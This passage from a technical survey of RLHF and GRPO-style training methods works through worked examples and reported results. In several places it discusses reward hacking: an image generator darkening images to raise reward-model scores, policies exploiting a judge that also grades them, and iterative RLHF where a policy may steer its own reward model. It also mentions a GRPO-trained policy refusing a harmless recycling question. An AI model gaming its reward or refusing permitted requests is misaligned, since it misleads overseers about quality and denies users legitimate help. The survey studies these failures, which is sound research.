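It is also possible to fit each response separately, but then $Z$ doesn't cancel. Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, introduced, sets $Z$ to 1. For each token $a$ after text $s$, the loss is

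$$L = \big(\log\pi(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s) - \hat A(s,a)/\beta\big)^2$$

The approximation works when advantages are small compared with $\beta$. If we treat each reply in the example as one token and set $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.39, so the targets for the three probabilities add up to 1.39, which no policy can match. The best fit in the first round is 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, well short of the optimum.

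APA samples from the previous round's policy and doesn't use importance ratios. Its advantages are estimates, so if a critic supplies the baseline, they can still be off by a constant. Zhu and colleagues found that, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, APA reached higher reward than PPO from the same number of samples, with comparable KL divergence and fewer sudden drops in performance.

Weighted imitation solves the problem of $Z$ differently. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, have the policy imitate its own samples, each with the weight

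$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\exp\left(\frac{A(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the penalty for distance from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for distance from the policy that produced the samples. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, so the constant for each prompt cancels. In the first round of the example, with $\alpha+\beta = 1$ and exact advantages, the weights are 0.50, 1.35 and 3.67. Imitation renormalises the probabilities, so it reaches the optimum that APA did not reach. The method collects new samples every round.

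In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and rewards from a larger one, this method's summaries won 98.3% of comparisons with the reference model's, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. RLOO won 80.2% and PPO won 65.9%. But this method's summaries were about 50% longer than RLOO's, and imitating the best of several samples scored 98.1%. On a conversation benchmark, with a stronger reward model, this method scored 8.53 and RLOO scored 8.50, a difference within the margin of error.

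#### GIFT

Group-relative implicit fine-tuning (GIFT; Wang, 2025) applies GRPO's standardisation to both sides of the regression. For each group, it computes the usual GRPO advantages from the rewards. It then subtracts the mean from the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, divides by their standard deviation, and minimises the squared difference between the standardised log-ratios and the advantages. Subtracting the mean removes $Z$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $\beta$.

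Without $\beta$, the loss no longer specifies how far the policy should move. Wang proves that the loss is zero exactly when the policy is the regularised optimum for some positive $\beta$, which can differ between prompts. In the three-reply example, the optimum for $\beta = 10$ barely moves from the reference and the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ almost always gives the polite reply, yet both have zero loss. Wang acknowledges that the theorem does not determine which of these optima training reaches. GIFT takes fresh samples from the current policy. Its gradient includes a term for how the policy affects which responses are sampled, so old samples would need a correction.

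Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters against a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, GIFT's length-controlled win rate was 48.8% for the smaller model and 61.4% for the larger, compared with 35.3% and 53.1% for GRPO. With the smaller model, GIFT's responses were almost twice as long as GRPO's, and GIFT scored slightly lower than GRPO (3.0 against 3.2) on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, when style was controlled for. Because GIFT leaves $\beta$ undetermined, the two methods may also have ended at different distances from the reference policy. GIFT also learned faster than GRPO on mathematics problems, which is harder to attribute to length or style.

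### Scoring responses by win rate

GRPO variants are now standard in post-training, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes, and preference reward models are still in use for open-ended tasks. Some recent methods keep GRPO but replace the raw scores with win rates inside the group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

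The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the response wins the comparison and 0 otherwise. Each reward now depends on the other responses, but subtracting the group mean adds no bias because the average win rate in a group is always one half. This constant average also makes the training reward useless for tracking progress.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used win rates to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. When the generator was trained on raw scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, its scores kept rising while its images became unnaturally dark, a case of reward hacking. Converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening, so the form of the reward mattered as well as the reward model.

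| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a model that compares pairs | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both benchmarks measure how well images follow the prompt. Converting the scores added less than a point on each, while switching to a model that compares two images directly added 5.1 and 2.4 points. The evidence that conversion reduces hacking is mainly how the images look. Comparing every pair also slows scoring, from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

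Wang and colleagues blame the hacking on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal scores. That cannot be the whole explanation, because win rates magnify them too. For the earlier scores of 1.00 to 1.03, win rates give exactly the same advantages as the scores themselves. The two methods differ when the scores are unevenly spaced:

| Score | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
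|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage from scores | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 1.73 |
| Win rate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Win rates limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, one unusually high score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, but the top win rate produces only 1.53. If a flaw in the reward model gives a few images very high scores, the policy learns less from those images with win rates than with raw scores. This may be why converting scores to win rates helped.

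#### Evidence from language models

In January 2026, Niu, He and colleagues tested the same conversion on text in *From Absolute to Relative*. They ranked the responses in a group and gave them evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, which equal the win rates when there are no ties. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing tasks. Converting scores to ranks raised the WritingBench result from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with another. Training with a new reward model that reads several responses together and ranks them raised it to 81.33. As with images, changing the reward model mattered far more than converting its scores. However, the new reward model also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking.

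In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, to score responses and to compare them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research answers, with eight responses per prompt. Besides comparing all pairs, they tried repeated knockout tournaments, in which a response earns a point for each round it wins.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
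|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, best of ten settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

GRPO clearly did better with comparisons than with scores. But GDPO, another group-based method, matched the pairwise win rates after two epochs using only scores, so comparisons are not the only remedy. The tournament's lead is also somewhat uncertain, because its ten settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 after two epochs and averaged 51.8, about a point above the pairwise win rates. Results also rose and fell as the number of tournaments increased. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would have scored well.

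### What happens to the margins

P3O and REBEL use the size of the reward gap between two responses, which a win rate discards. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, 52% of labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response if the gap is 0.1, compared with 88% if it is 2. Once a trainer converts these scores to wins, a near tie counts as much as a clear preference, and prompts on which all responses are about equally good get as much weight as prompts on which the choice matters.

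Ignoring the size of reward differences matters most when a policy's answers are usually slightly better but sometimes much worse. Suppose a safe way of answering always scores 1.0, while a risky one scores 1.1 in 60% of cases and −5 in the other 40%. The risky answers average −1.34, so maximising expected reward favours the safe ones. But a risky answer beats a safe one 60% of the time, so training on win rates favours the risky ones.

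Discarding the margins makes sense if they are mostly noise. He et al. provide some evidence about whether judges' scores are reliable. They asked ten language models either to score two responses separately or to choose the better one, and compared the results with human preferences. For every model, scoring agreed with people more often than choosing did. On summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 76.1% of the time when scoring and 72.9% when choosing. On harmlessness, it agreed 79.1% of the time when scoring and 55.6% when choosing. This counts against the claim that language models judge better by comparing. However, the comparison tests only whether the scores put responses in the right order, so the margins could still be unreliable.

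If the score gaps are reliable, a trainer can replace each win or loss with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, which reflects the size of each gap and keeps rewards bounded. Scores of 1.00 to 1.03 then give rewards between 0.495 and 0.505, so near ties have little effect as long as the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example with the risky answers, their average reward against a safe answer falls from 0.60 to 0.32, so training favours the safe answers again.

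## How can PPO optimise an objective that is not an expected reward?

PPO's update needs one number for each response, but the policy gradient doesn't require that number to be a reward. This matters because people often want something other than a high average score. For example, if an application samples four replies and shows the user only the best one, only the best reply's quality matters.

### The effective reward

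Let $F$ be any smooth function of the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses to a prompt. The chain rule and the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\nabla\log\pi$ give

$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_y \frac{\partial F}{\partial\pi(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\pi(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad R_\pi(y) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial\pi(y)}$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with the reward replaced by the effective reward, $R_\pi(y)$. If $F$ is the expected reward, $R_\pi(y)$ is $r(y)$. If $F$ is the KL-regularised objective, $R_\pi(y)$ is the penalised reward minus $\beta$, a constant that doesn't change the gradient. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to GRPO by using the effective reward and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

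Take best-of-two sampling, which draws two responses and keeps the one with the higher reward. The objective and its effective reward are

$$F = \sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi(y')\max\big(r(y),r(y')\big), \qquad R_\pi(y) = 2\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\max\big(r(y),r(y')\big)$$

In the example with the student's email, the reference policy gives the curt, plain and polite replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. If the first draw is curt, the better of the two draws has an average reward of $0.3\times1+0.2\times2 = 0.7$. The curt reply's effective reward is twice that, 1.4, because both draws get credit for the same maximum. The plain reply's is 2.4 and the polite reply's is 4.0. The baseline is the average effective reward under the policy, 2.22, which is twice the expected best-of-two reward. The advantages are therefore −0.82, 0.18 and 1.78.

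For best-of-$N$ sampling, let $C(r)$ be the probability that a response from the policy scores at most $r$. The effective reward has slope $N\,C(r)^{N-1}$ in $r$, because raising a response's reward raises the maximum only if none of the other $N-1$ draws scores higher. The table gives the advantages for several objectives. The last row is for soft selection, which reweights the policy's responses by $e^{r/\tau}$, here with $\tau = 1$.

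| Objective | Curt | Plain | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.70 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Best of two | −0.82 | 0.18 | 1.78 |
| Best of four | −0.66 | −0.16 | 1.89 |
| Worst of two | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Soft selection | −0.48 | −0.34 | 1.72 |

With four draws, the plain reply has a negative advantage even though its reward is above average, because the other three draws include something at least as good 87.5% of the time. Under soft selection, a rare reply with a reward of −3 would have an effective reward of about −0.08, much closer to zero than the curt reply's, because the selection step would almost never choose it. Training this way does little to discourage terrible responses, which is a problem if someone later uses the policy without the selection step.

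The effective reward usually depends on the current policy, so the trainer has to recompute it as the policy changes. Once the probabilities reach 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the best-of-two effective rewards are 2.70, 3.06 and 4.00. The gap between curt and polite has halved because the other draw is now usually polite, so a curt draw lowers the expected best-of-two reward by less. If PPO uses a critic, the critic has to predict this changing reward.

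Estimating the effective reward from the sampled group can also introduce a bias. The obvious estimate for best-of-two compares each response with all $G$ responses in the group, including itself, and the maximum of a response and itself is just its own reward. After subtracting the group mean, the average gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{G-2}{G}\,\nabla F + \frac{2}{G}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

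Plain expected reward gets a quarter of the weight with eight responses and all of it with two. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself removes the second term, and the remaining factor $(G-2)/G$ only shrinks the gradient. Groups then need at least three responses, because two responses share a single maximum and get the same score.

### Win rate against a fixed opponent

A win rate against a fixed opponent avoids both problems. If the opponent is a policy $\mu$, the objective is

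$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

This is linear in $\pi$, so the effective reward is $w(y)$, the chance that the response beats the opponent, and it stays the same throughout training. The opponent's responses are separate draws, so even one of them gives an unbiased estimate. With the reference policy as the opponent and Bradley–Terry preferences, the three replies have effective rewards of 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760. The average starts at one half, like the win rates inside a GRPO group, but it can rise, and a policy that always gave the polite reply would win 76% of the time. (If the opponent learns too, the problem becomes a game.)

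Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support without further assumptions. They require the evaluation to agree with preferences when the model and its opponent can each give only one response, so the score in that case must be $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability that people prefer the model's response and $h$ is an increasing function. They also require the score of a mixture of two models to be the average of their scores, weighted by how often each is used, and likewise for mixtures of prompts or opponents. Every model is a mixture of models that always give the same response, so the score must be the average of $h(P(y\succ y'))$ over prompts and pairs of responses, with $y$ from the model and $y'$ from its opponent.

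The proof is sound, but the result is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate", suggests, because the choice of $h$ is still open. If $h$ is the identity, the score is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ is the logit, the inverse of the logistic function, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score is the average reward minus the opponent's average reward, so the family also includes standard RLHF. These two scores can favour different policies even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Against an opponent whose reward is always 0, a policy that gets a reward of 2 in 60% of cases and −5 in the rest wins 53% of comparisons, but its average reward is −0.8. Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley–Terry, all choices of $h$ have the same optimum if there is no penalty, so the choice matters when a KL penalty or imperfect training keeps the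 policy from reaching that optimum.

The condition on mixtures is also restrictive, because it excludes objectives that depend on the best or worst of several samples. Under best-of-two, for example, a mixture of two models can do better than either model alone.

In practice, the choice of objective mattered less than how well PPO optimised it. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8b on two dialogue datasets with three choices of $h$, four values of $\beta$ and three sources of preference probabilities, one of which was the judge that also graded the results. No choice of $h$ gave consistently better results, and neither did using the grading judge. In one series, the win rate over the starting model was 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% as $\beta$ rose from 0.001 to 1, which looks much more like unstable training than an effect of $\beta$. Ordinary RLHF had the highest win rate on each dataset (70.5%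 and 66.7%), but its lead was smaller than the margin of error. Training loss predicted the test win rate better than any design choice did, partly because the loss is itself an estimate of a transformed win rate plus a penalty.

### Training for a known selection step

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) considers models whose outputs go through a known procedure, such as best-of-$N$, before anyone sees them. Its objective is the trained model's win rate against the reference model after the procedure is applied to both, minus the usual KL penalty. The paper proves that, for any such procedure, there is a transformed reward for which ordinary RLHF gives the optimal policy.

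The existence of such a reward is not surprising. Any policy $\pi^*$ that gives some probability to every response is the optimum of ordinary RLHF for its own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The useful part is their theorem about what the transformed reward has to be:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad R(y) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial\pi(y)}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi^*}$$

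where $F$ is the win rate after the procedure. So $R$ is the effective reward at the optimum, and each equation needs the answer to the other. For three replies this is easy to solve. If we take the expected best-of-two reward as $F$ and set $\beta = 1$, the optimum is about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. It keeps more curt replies than the 0.18 that is optimal for plain expected reward, because the selection step filters many of them out. For a language model, nobody can solve the equations directly.

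InfAlign's practical method gets around this in three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward. For each prompt, sample 100 responses from the reference model and replace a response's reward with the share of these it beats, counting ties as half.
2. Transform the calibrated reward $u$ with a function suited to the procedure, such as $e^{10u}$ for best-of-four or $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-four.
3. Run PPO with the KL penalty on the result.

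Calibration makes it possible to choose the transformation in advance. If rewards are continuous, the reference model's calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any prompt and reward model. For procedures that use only the ranking of responses, the win rate and KL divergence then depend only on the transformation and $\beta$. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore compare transformations on a simple simulated model and reuse the best ones on real models.

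The curt, plain and polite replies have calibrated rewards of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90. After the transformation $e^{10u}$, moving from plain to polite increases the reward 11 times as much as moving from curt to plain. With $-e^{-10u}$, nearly all the gain comes from avoiding the curt reply. The second transformation suits safety training against an attacker who samples a model repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer.

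They tested the method with PaLM-2 models, using a larger reward model as the judge. Compared with the best competing method, best-of-four win rates were up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation, and worst-of-four win rates were up to 5% higher on harmlessness. Calibration without further transformation also improved the ordinary win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness, and reduced reward hacking. One likely reason is that a response that beats all 100 reference samples already has the maximum reward, so raising its reward model score further doesn't increase the reward. This cap also stops the policy from learning to improve on such responses.

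#### Recomputing the reward during training

Takakura and colleagues' non-linear GRPO re-estimates the effective reward from each group of samples, so it can handle several reward models at once and objectives other than win rates. They mainly use it to train a single model for people with conflicting preferences, each of whom picks the best of $N$ samples by their own standard.

In their example, responses are numbers between 0 and 1. One user's reward is $1-y^2$, which is highest at 0, and the other's is $1-(1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. Maximising the average reward gives a policy that always answers 0.5, which earns 0.75 from each user. If each user picks the better of two samples, the optimal policy is uniform between 0 and 1 and earns 0.83 from each. Without the selection step, the uniform policy would earn 0.67.

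The same trade-off appeared in their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Models trained by non-linear GRPO achieved better combinations of the two rewards than models trained by standard GRPO when best-of-four sampling was used, but not without it. In a simpler test, one reward favoured responses of length 50 and another favoured responses of length 150. Standard GRPO produced medium-length responses that suited neither reward, while non-linear GRPO produced both short and long ones.

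Takakura and colleagues prove that, for best-of-$N$ objectives with a KL penalty, exact updates converge exponentially fast to the optimum. When the effective rewards are estimated, an error term remains. Their bound on the squared estimation error shrinks as one over the number of samples, but it is loose for small groups. For best-of-four with the eight samples they used, the bound is 18 times the squared maximum reward, although the error as they measure it can't exceed 4 times that square. The support for using eight samples therefore comes from their experiments. Their estimate also compares each response with itself, so it has the bias towards plain expected reward described above. However, it can train for best-of-16 from only eight samples, whereas the existing unbiased estimators need at least $N$ samples.

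### Divergences between good and bad responses

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expected reward with a divergence. This divergence measures how well the policy separates responses with above-average reward from those with below-average reward, and is not a new penalty for leaving the reference policy.

An $f$-divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by averaging $f(P/Q)$ over $Q$, where $f$ is a convex function. Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. Each $f$-divergence is also the solution to a maximisation problem,

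$$D_f(P\|Q) = \sup_T\big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[T(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f^*(T(y))]\big\}$$

where $T$ is any function that scores responses and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. In f-GRPO, $P$ covers the above-average responses, $Q$ covers the below-average ones, and $T$ is an increasing function of the policy's implicit reward $u$. Maximising over $T$ therefore means training the policy until its implicit reward tells the two groups apart.

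The gradient is still a policy gradient. It multiplies each response's GRPO advantage by a weight that depends on the response's reward and probability, and by a factor that depends on the divergence. For the KL divergence, this factor is 1 for above-average responses and $e^{u-1}$ for below-average ones, so the update discourages a bad response less as the policy makes it rarer. For the reverse KL divergence, the factor is $e^{-u}$ for above-average responses and 1 for below-average ones, so the update encourages a good response less as the policy makes it more likely.

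Haldar and colleagues prove that, with very large groups and exact optimisation, each round leaves probability only on responses that score above the previous policy's average reward. In the example, the first round removes the curt reply and leaves the plain and polite ones at 0.6 and 0.4. The average reward is now 1.4, so the second round leaves only the polite reply. This happens at every value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer limits how far the policy finally moves. That is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model than when it comes from a program that checks the answers.

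The experiments fit this reading. On mathematics, with checked answers, f-GRPO usually ranked somewhat above GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 60.6% on MATH500 and the six divergences scored between 61.2% and 61.9%. On safety, with a learned reward model, Haldar and colleagues averaged measures of robustness and general ability for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Combined score |
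|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.2 |
| f-GRPO, six divergences | 37.0 to 54.6 |
| Preference pairs only, six divergences | 51.2 to 66.1 |
| Half f-GRPO, half preference pairs | 53.3 to 66.3 |

f-GRPO mostly beat GRPO, but adding preference pairs helped much more than changing the divergence. In one example from a smaller model, GRPO had led the policy to refuse a harmless question about recycling, while the policy trained on the mixture answered it.

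### When the policy shapes its own reward model

So far the reward model has been fixed, but many developers run RLHF in repeated rounds, retraining the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's responses. The policy therefore affects its future reward in two ways, through the responses it gives and through the reward model that those responses help to train. Standard PPO accounts only for the first. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) derive the term that accounts for the second in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

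Let the reward model's parameters $\phi$ minimise the loss $\sum_y\pi(y)\,\ell(y;\phi)$ plus a regulariser, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of this total loss. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and it must stay zero when $\pi(y)$ changes slightly. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi) + H\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\pi(y)} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\pi(y)} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi)$$

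Leaving the KL penalty aside, the policy's objective is $F = \sum_y\pi(y)\,r_\phi(y)$, in which $\phi$ now depends on $\pi$. Its effective reward is

$$R_\pi(y) = r_\phi(y) - \bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi), \qquad \bar g = \sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')$$

The second part is the steering term. It measures how training the reward model on $y$ would change the policy's average score.

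The steering term can supply the entire learning signal. Suppose the reward model has a single parameter and gives every reply the same score. Trained by squared error on the true values 0, 1 and 2, it learns their mean under the policy, 0.7. All three replies then get the same reward, so standard PPO learns nothing. The steering term is the true value minus 0.7, and adding it makes the effective rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the reward model instead fits the true values perfectly, $\nabla_\phi\ell = 0$ everywhere and the steering term vanishes.

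The first case generalises to any reward model that includes a free constant and is trained to minimise squared error on the policy's own responses. The model's average score on those responses must equal their average true value, so maximising the full objective maximises true value, even if the reward model is poor. Bradley–Terry training loses this guarantee because comparisons don't determine the constant. The steering term could then reward the policy for producing data that inflates its future scores, which is a worrying incentive to build in deliberately.

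#### Experiments on alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the name alignment collapse for what happens when standard training ignores the steering term: the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting data reinforces those errors. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the term to the reward. Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for large models, so they replace it with the identity matrix, and they replace $\bar g$ with the gradient of the response's own score. With squared error and true value $U(y)$, the correction becomes

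$$-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2$$

The approximation always lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones. The exact term can have either sign, so the approximation may be safer.

In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural reward model, standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. However, FPO had access to the true values. Either of two ordinary changes to the reward model also largely stopped the drift in standard training: enlarging its two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, or training it on all past data instead of the 50 most recent samples. A buffer of 500 samples did not reliably help. The derivation also assumes a strongly convex loss, and that assumption failed at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues checked it.

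They then ran 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. They retrained only the final layer of the reward model, using preferences from a frozen copy of the starting model. Since the true value is unknown in practice, they also tested a version of FPO that estimates the reward model's error from its last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score relative to the alternative, the reward model had probably been overrating it.

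Another language model compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated errors against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first comparison favours FPO, because FPO used the true preferences when choosing answers and standard training did not. Those preferences were also derived from the probability that the frozen starting model assigned to each answer, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to where it started, much as a KL penalty would. The second comparison is fairer, and FPO's advantage in it is small. The one-sided p-value of 0.029 accounts for variation between questions but not between training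 runs, since each method was run only once. The policy also learned by imitating its best-scoring answer instead of by PPO, so the experiment doesn't test the steering term inside a policy gradient.

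## How can a model be trained on preferences that no reward function fits?

Retraining a reward model helps only if some reward function can describe people's preferences. Majorities can make that impossible even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three readers rank three replies to the student's email:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | C | A | B |
| Reader 2 | B | C | A |
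| Reader 3 | A | B | C |

If two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a reward function that fits the majority would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that this rules out every model in which the majority favours the response with the higher reward, not only Bradley–Terry. One person can produce the same cycle by judging replies on three criteria, such as accuracy, tone and brevity, and picking whichever reply is better on two. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) traces this two-out-of-three rule to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May.

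A reward model trained on preferences that no reward function fits still produces scores, but they depend on which policy wrote the responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and the training pairs come from a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy. But it gets the individual pairs wrong, predicting that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 35% and C beats A 53%. C has the highest reward, so training without a KL penalty would lead to a policy that always answers C, even though B beats C 80% of the time. If the training pairs had come from a policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the reward model would have ranked A first.

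### The preference game

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two responses together and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y')$ that people prefer the first. Averaging over responses gives the probability $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ that one policy beats another. Two players then each choose a policy, and the first player's score is

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

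The first player wants this score to be high and the second wants it to be low, so each pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The Nash policy is the one with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one such policy exists when $\beta$ is positive. The game is symmetric, so both players choose this policy and the score is one half. No other policy can score above one half against it once the penalties are included.

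Against a fixed opponent $\mu$, the problem is the familiar KL-regularised one with $P(y\succ\mu)$ as the reward, and the best response is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$. The Nash policy is the best response to itself:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference policy gives replies A, B and C in the cycle probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta = 0.1$, the Nash policy gives them probabilities of 0.410, 0.253 and 0.337. Maximising the win rate against the fixed reference policy instead gives 0.581, 0.105 and 0.314. An opponent that always answers C beats this second policy 64% of the time, but beats the Nash policy only 55% of the time. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the Nash policy approaches an even mix of the three replies, which no opponent can beat more than half the time.

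Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures suit a divided population better than a single answer does. In their example, three groups of people each care about only one pair of responses, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy without a penalty gives the responses with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. A policy that only maximises a fitted reward always gives the same response, and a small change in group sizes switches which one. A KL penalty weakens this contrast, because the fitted rewards differ by only a few hundredths. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary RLHF would give the three responses with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32.

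### Self-play as a policy gradient

The obvious way to train a policy against itself is to differentiate $P(\pi\succ\pi)$, but this fails. Since $P(y\succ y')$ and $P(y'\succ y)$ add up to one, every policy beats itself exactly half the time. The effective reward of every response is therefore the same:

$$R_\pi(y) = \sum_{y'}\pi(y')\big[P(y\succ y') + P(y'\succ y)\big] = 1$$

The two KL penalties cancel as well, so the full gradient is zero. Any change that helps the policy as the first player helps it equally as the second.

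The solution is to treat the opponent as a frozen copy of the policy during each gradient step and to refresh the copy afterwards. Only the first player's gradient then remains:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[\Big(P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The policy's average win rate against a copy of itself is always one half, so training can use one half as the exact baseline for the preference, without a critic to estimate it.

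At the start of training in the example, the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero. Reply A ties with itself, usually beats B and usually loses to C, so its win rate is $0.5\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.53$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Win rate against the policy | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Advantage | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
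| Gradient on the logit | 0.015 | −0.027 | 0.012 |

C has the largest advantage because it beats A, the most common reply, but this advantage depends on the current mix of replies. Once C is common, B starts to do well against the policy, and later A does. Without a penalty, the policy can keep cycling this way. Many older algorithms for games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing every version of the language model. A useful guarantee for language models therefore has to cover the last policy.

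#### The two-sample form and Online IPO

As with the pairwise gradient for rewards, we can swap the two responses and average the two versions. Write $\ell(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, and let $p$ be a single label that is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if $y'$ wins. Swapping the responses flips the sign of $p-\tfrac12$. For the penalty, each response's log-ratio serves as the leave-one-out baseline for the other's. The result is

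$$g = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p - \tfrac12 - \beta[\ell(y)-\ell(y')]\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big)\Big]$$

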